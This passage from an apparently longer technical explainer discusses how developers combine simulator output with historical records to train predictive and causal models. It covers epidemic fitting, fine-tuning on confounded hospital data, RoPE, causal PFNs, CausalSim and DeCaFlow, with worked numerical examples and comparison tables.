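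In his defence, Forrester argued that policy makers always rely on models, usually in their heads. A computer model lets other people examine and change its assumptions, and it can reveal feedback that intuition misses. This is a good argument for using simulation to work through disagreements. It is weaker for a network trained on the simulator's runs, because a user who receives only a prediction can't see the simulator's rule about who moves where.

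Recht also objects that a system in which small changes have surprising consequences is equally sensitive to one bad modelling choice. Being able to adjust a simulation, Recht argues, makes it feel more trustworthy than it is. Recht adds that the predicted doom never came, but this is less decisive for the world model, because the deadline for its prediction is still 45 years away.

Chatha and colleagues defend a more modest use of simulation. They write that competing models during COVID-19 sometimes produced poor long-term forecasts but still helped to project the effects of public health measures. They recommend comparing several well-informed models rather than searching for "one true model". For the housing question, that would mean running simulators written by people who disagree about migration. If the simulators produced opposite results, the city would at least know which rule to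 investigate.

The same dispute has come up again over language models that answer surveys as if they were a plumber or a schoolteacher. Recht sees little harm in training a recommendation system on such answers, provided its developers then test it on real users, for instance by randomly assigning some of them to the new system. In that case, it doesn't matter whether the simulated plumber resembles a real one. But a researcher who studies simulated people to avoid asking real ones has no such test.

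## How can simulated data and historical records be used together?

Developers who train a recommendation system on simulated people and then test it on real users need both kinds of data. A simulator can produce interventions and rare conditions that nobody has recorded. Real data show how often each situation occurs and whether the system's predictions come true. Developers can also use records earlier, while they build the simulator or train the system, but this brings in any confounding in the records.

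### Fitting the simulator to records

The simplest way to combine the two is to adjust the simulator's parameters until its output resembles the records, then generate training data with the fitted values. For an epidemic, developers might try many transmission rates, compare each simulated case curve with the reported one, and keep the rates that fit well. The network then trains on simulated outbreaks similar to the real one instead of a very wide range of outbreaks.

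Fitting a simulator to historical records can also distort its parameters to make up for whatever the simulator leaves out. Suppose infections in a city are steady, with each case infecting one other person on average. The health agency then expands testing, and reported cases quadruple in four weeks. A simulator that assumes a constant reporting rate can match this increase only by raising transmission. If people recover at a rate of 0.2 per day, each case in the fitted simulator infects about 1.25 others.

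Although the simulator fits the records, it would badly underestimate the effect of a policy that cut transmission by a fifth. It would predict that infections stay level, because each case would infect 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 other person. In reality, each case would infect 0.8 others, and infections would halve about every 17 days.

*Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023) found this kind of error in test systems whose true parameters were known. When the simulator was wrong, the standard network's estimates were far from the true values, while estimates from a network trained to summarise simulated and real data in similar ways stayed close to them.

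Another remedy is to model the simulator's error explicitly, so that the parameters aren't adjusted to compensate for it. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) tested this on an epidemic with a deliberately faulty simulator. The estimated transmission and recovery rates were close to the true ones, with reasonable uncertainty. The method was stable with more than 100 real observations, but its intervals were unreliable when there were very few.

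Neither remedy removes confounding, so the two rival hospital models would still fit the same records equally well. Fitting also cannot determine the effect of something that never happened, such as a school closure in a country that has never had one.

### Fine-tuning on records

Developers can instead train a network on simulations and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on real data. The network may need fewer real records because it has already learned something useful from the simulations. In the Los Alamos study of COVID-19 forecasts, the best networks had trained on both simulated and real outbreaks. But for the network trained on abstract decision problems, that earlier training sometimes helped little when it was fine-tuned on robot recordings.

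Fine-tuning can also erase what a network learned earlier. *Frozen in Time* (2026) took a model trained on many kinds of physics simulation and fine-tuned it first on simulated flow past a cylinder, then on real measurements of fluid flow. Within five passes through the cylinder simulations, the model's error on simulated sound waves rose to between 4.6 and 14.6 times its earlier level. Fine-tuning on the real measurements then made it worse on the simulated cylinder flow. Keeping 1% simulated data in the real training set recovered over 65% of the lost performance.

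Confounded records cause a more serious problem. Suppose a network has learned from randomised runs of a correct simulator that 70% of patients recover with treatment and 50% without. Its developers then fine-tune it on the hospital's records, which omit severity. Treated patients in those records recover 58% of the time and untreated patients 62%, so training moves the predictions towards these figures. Halfway there, the estimated effect has fallen from +20 points to +8, and by the end it is −4. The network's accuracy on held-out records improves throughout, so developers who rely on that ordinary test would see a reason to continue.

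Keeping some simulated patients in the training set wouldn't necessarily help. If they made up 1% of the examples and the network couldn't distinguish them from real patients, it would estimate an effect of about −3.8. If it could distinguish them, it might keep the right answer for simulated patients but learn the wrong one for real patients.

Giving the network both the doctor's choice and the treatment is safer, as in one version of the simulated hospital. For patients whom the doctor would treat, the simulator gives recovery rates of 58% with treatment and 38% without. All of these patients received treatment in the hospital's records, so the records contain only the 58% rate, which matches the simulator. Fine-tuning on the records therefore doesn't directly push the network to change the 38%, but the records can't confirm it either. Fine-tuning on a randomised trial avoids the problem.

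### Correcting answers with a few real measurements

Sometimes researchers can measure the quantity they want to infer, but only in a few cases. For example, they might want to infer the state of a patient's heart from a signal that is easy to record, and have direct measurements for a small number of patients. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, developed a method called RoPE for this situation:

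1. They train a network on simulations to estimate the hidden quantity. Part of the network condenses each observation into a short summary.
2. They fine-tune a copy of that part on the few measured cases. For each case, they run the simulator with the measured value and train the copy to give the real observation the same summary as the simulated ones.
3. They match a batch of new real observations to new simulations using optimal transport, which looks for the matching with the smallest total distance between summaries. A real observation can match several simulations, each with its own weight.
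4. They average the original network's answers for the matched simulations, using those weights.

In one test, the task was to infer the position of a hatch in a wind tunnel from an air pressure curve. If a real curve matched a simulation with the hatch at 10 degrees (weight 0.7) and another with it at 20 degrees (weight 0.3), the weighted average estimate would be 13 degrees.

Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on four simulated problems and two physical devices. It was the only method that consistently narrowed the range of plausible values without becoming overconfident. Fine-tuning without the matching step did poorly on every task except the epidemic task, where the simulator's error was negligible. Matching without fine-tuning did about as well as the full method on three tasks, including the wind tunnel.

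As the number of measured cases grew, networks trained directly on them often matched or outperformed RoPE, although they tended to be overconfident. On the light tunnel, RoPE remained the best method even with more than 1,000 measured cases. The simulator for the light tunnel was very crude, drawing a plain coloured hexagon in place of each photograph.

RoPE assumes that a real observation contains no information about the hidden quantity beyond what is in the matching simulation. This stops the network from learning shortcuts from a few cases, but it also prevents RoPE from using a relationship that the simulator lacks. The measured cases should also come from the same population as the new ones. A clinic might measure only young patients and then use RoPE on old ones. If the two groups didn't overlap at all, Wehenkel and colleagues would expect the answers to fall back towards the simulator's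 prior.

The matching also needs many new observations at once. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) classifies RoPE as transductive, meaning the answer for one case depends on the others in its batch. *MA-SBI* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports testing its own reimplementation of RoPE with only 12 observations. A classifier could tell RoPE's answers from the correct ones about 89% of the time, where 50% would be ideal. With 200 observations, this fell only to about 86%, still worse than a network without the correction.

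Wehenkel and colleagues warn that a small set of real measurements may not be enough when there are many hidden quantities. *Mind the Gap* (2025), however, used optimal transport and real control data to correct a particle-physics simulator, and found that this worked well with high-dimensional observations for one important class of models.

Researchers can't measure a treatment's effect on a single patient in this way, so for a causal question the closest equivalent is a small randomised trial. Even with only 100 patients in each group, the margin of error would be about 13 points, small enough to reject a prediction of −4 if the trial found an effect of 20.

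### Telling the network part of the causal graph

People often know something about the causes behind their records, but not enough to write a simulator. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a causal PFN on invented systems and let users give it this knowledge along with their records. For each pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first is known to cause the second, −1 if it is known not to, and 0 if neither is known.

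A user can enter an indirect cause, such as smoking causing cancer, without knowing each biological step. The order of events also rules out many causal links, since nothing that happened after a treatment can have caused it.

The network is a transformer, which processes each variable partly by using information about the others. When the user specifies that one variable causes another, the network gives the cause more weight when processing the effect. It gives less weight to variables the user has ruled out as causes. The network learns the size of these adjustments in training, and a second component gives it a summary of the whole graph.

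In a simple test, the true equation was Y = 0.25T + noise, with normally distributed noise, so the records were consistent with either T causing Y or Y causing T. If someone sets T to 2, Y should average 0.5. A network that assigns equal probability to both directions will predict 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0, because changing T would have no effect if Y were the cause. Once the researchers supplied the fact that T causes Y, the network's predictions matched the correct effect.

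They also tested it on benchmarks with simulated outcomes and no hidden confounding. They gave the network the causal links implied by the absence of hidden confounding, but not the links among people's characteristics. The table shows the relative error in the estimated average effect; always guessing zero would give an error of 1.

| Benchmark | Ordinary prediction | Causal network without the knowledge | Causal network with it |
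|---|---|---|---|
| Infant health (IHDP) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Causal inference competition (ACIC) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Job training (CPS) | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Job training (PSID) | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

Partial knowledge helped on three of the four benchmarks, though an error of 0.70 is still very large. The fourth has a very uneven split between treated and untreated people, and partial knowledge helped there too after the researchers rebalanced the data. CausalPFN, whose training assumes no hidden confounding, did best overall on these benchmarks.

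The network's accuracy fell quickly as Reuter and colleagues reversed more of the causal directions they gave it, but only gradually as they marked more links unknown. A doctor who isn't sure whether poor sleep causes a patient's pain or results from it should therefore enter 0 to mark the link unknown. The method assumes that the records include every relevant variable, so it can't represent the severity that the hospital didn't record.

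### Simulators learned from streaming logs

Researchers can try to learn a simulator from records instead of writing one. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) did this for video streaming. A streaming service sends a video in chunks lasting a few seconds, and an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each chunk. Higher quality makes a chunk larger, and the video stalls if a chunk takes too long to download.

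Engineers often test a new algorithm by replaying the download speeds from old sessions. This assumes the speed would have been the same whatever the algorithm chose, but a connection takes time to reach full speed. Suppose it delivers 5 megabits in the first second and 10 in each second after that. A 5-megabit chunk takes one second, so the log records a speed of 5 megabits per second. A simulator that replays this speed predicts that a 25-megabit chunk will take five seconds, when it would take three. Logs from an algorithm that tends to choose small chunks can therefore make one that tends to choose large chunks look worse than it is.

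The state of the network is a hidden confounder because it influences both the chosen quality and the recorded speed. CausalSim estimates this state using logs from Puffer, a public streaming service that assigns algorithms to viewers at random, so every algorithm should face the same mix of network conditions.

In a simplified version of the method, the speed is the quality of the connection multiplied by a number that depends on the chunk size. If viewers randomly assigned small chunks average 4 megabits per second and those assigned large chunks average 6, large chunks must raise the speed by half. A session that reached 3 with small chunks would have reached 4.5 with large ones. If the service had given large chunks mainly to viewers with good connections, this calculation would have exaggerated the effect of chunk size.

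The full system uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden network conditions from the log, and the second uses those estimates to predict what happens next. The third uses the same estimates to predict which algorithm the viewer had. The first network is trained to make this last prediction fail, because estimates that can be used to predict the algorithm aren't independent of it.

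Alomar and colleagues used data from more than 230,000 sessions to train CausalSim on four algorithms and predict the results of a fifth. Its predictions of the stall rate, the share of time viewers spend waiting, were off by 2–28%. A simulator that replayed the recorded speeds was off by 49–68%, and a neural network trained on the logs in the ordinary way was off by 29–187%. On another measure, that network was slightly better than CausalSim in about 30% of comparisons, mostly when the old and new algorithms behaved alike.

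The researchers then used CausalSim to improve BOLA1, an algorithm that had stalled 82% more than a rival, BBA. They tried over 150 settings in simulation and tested one of the new versions on Puffer. The replay simulator had predicted that this version would stall 34% more than BBA, while CausalSim had predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the new version. In the real test, BBA stalled 43% more. Researchers had been using the replay simulator for a decade, according to Zewe (2023) in *Researchers create a tool for accurately simulating complex systems*.

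This is unusually good evidence for a learned simulator, because the simulator correctly predicted the result of a new intervention. But its causal information came from Puffer's randomised experiment as well as from the model's design. The method also assumes that the algorithm can't change the hidden conditions, so Alomar and colleagues note that it wouldn't work for a policy that sends data by a different route, where conditions would be different.

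### Learning a simulator without an experiment

*DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator on historical records that contain no randomised experiment. The user must supply the causal graph, and the variables must be continuous. The generator can then estimate the outcomes of interventions and counterfactuals, even with some hidden confounders. It did better than existing methods on several tests, including Ecoli70, a dataset with three hidden confounders and dozens of recorded variables.

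If the graph and the records alone aren't enough to identify an effect, DeCaFlow can use proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about a hidden confounder. Suppose the hospital doesn't record severity but does record the result of a blood test taken before treatment and whether each patient came by ambulance. The test is positive for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and the same percentages came by ambulance. Half of all patients test positive.

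Among treated patients who came without an ambulance, half test positive and 70% recover. Among untreated patients who came by ambulance, half also test positive, but only 50% recover. Since the test results match, both groups must contain the same mix of severe and mild cases as the whole hospital. The 20-point difference in their recovery rates is therefore the true effect of treatment. When no groups match this way, the analyst has to solve equations that relate recovery to the test results.

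*ProximalFM* (Muller, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind this kind of calculation. The ambulance may affect recovery only through treatment, and the test result must depend only on severity, not on the ambulance or the treatment. Every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment. The proxies must also carry enough information about the hidden confounder, a condition called completeness. This condition could fail if patients could be mildly, moderately or severely ill, because two groups with the same share of positive tests might contain different mixes of the three.

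Historical records can't show whether completeness holds, so a learned simulator can reproduce the records well and still give the wrong effect if the proxies are poor. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) describes another generator learned from records, but it relies on the stronger assumption that there are no hidden confounders.

Muller and colleagues also trained a PFN on invented systems with hidden confounders and proxies. It handles yes-or-no treatments, and users specify which columns are proxies for the hidden confounder. Its advantage over other methods was largest when hidden confounding was substantial and the proxies were weak. Even in the simulator, the researchers couldn't guarantee completeness for every system, so as a rule of thumb they gave each kind of proxy more variables than there were hidden confounders.

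Tests of such methods need to include cases where the assumptions fail. In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often test only on systems whose effects are identifiable. Their program generates random causal systems, optionally with hidden variables, and calculates the true answers. Developers can use it to measure how much a method's errors grow when its assumptions are wrong. Only a real experiment, however, can show whether those assumptions are wrong in a particular hospital.

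### Records, simulation or both

| | Records only | Simulation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of causal knowledge | Assumptions about how the records arose, or random assignment within them | The rules that the programmers wrote | The programmers' rules, plus assumptions or experiments that help interpret the records |
| Coverage of unseen conditions | Poor, because the model has to extrapolate | Any condition the simulator can represent | As wide as the simulator's, but records can check only conditions that occurred |
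| Main error | Confounding | A wrong or missing mechanism | Fitted parameters that hide a missing mechanism, or confounded records that override a correct simulated effect |
| Evidence that would expose the error | A randomised trial or natural experiment | Real results of the simulated interventions | A randomised trial that the developers didn't use for fitting or fine-tuning |
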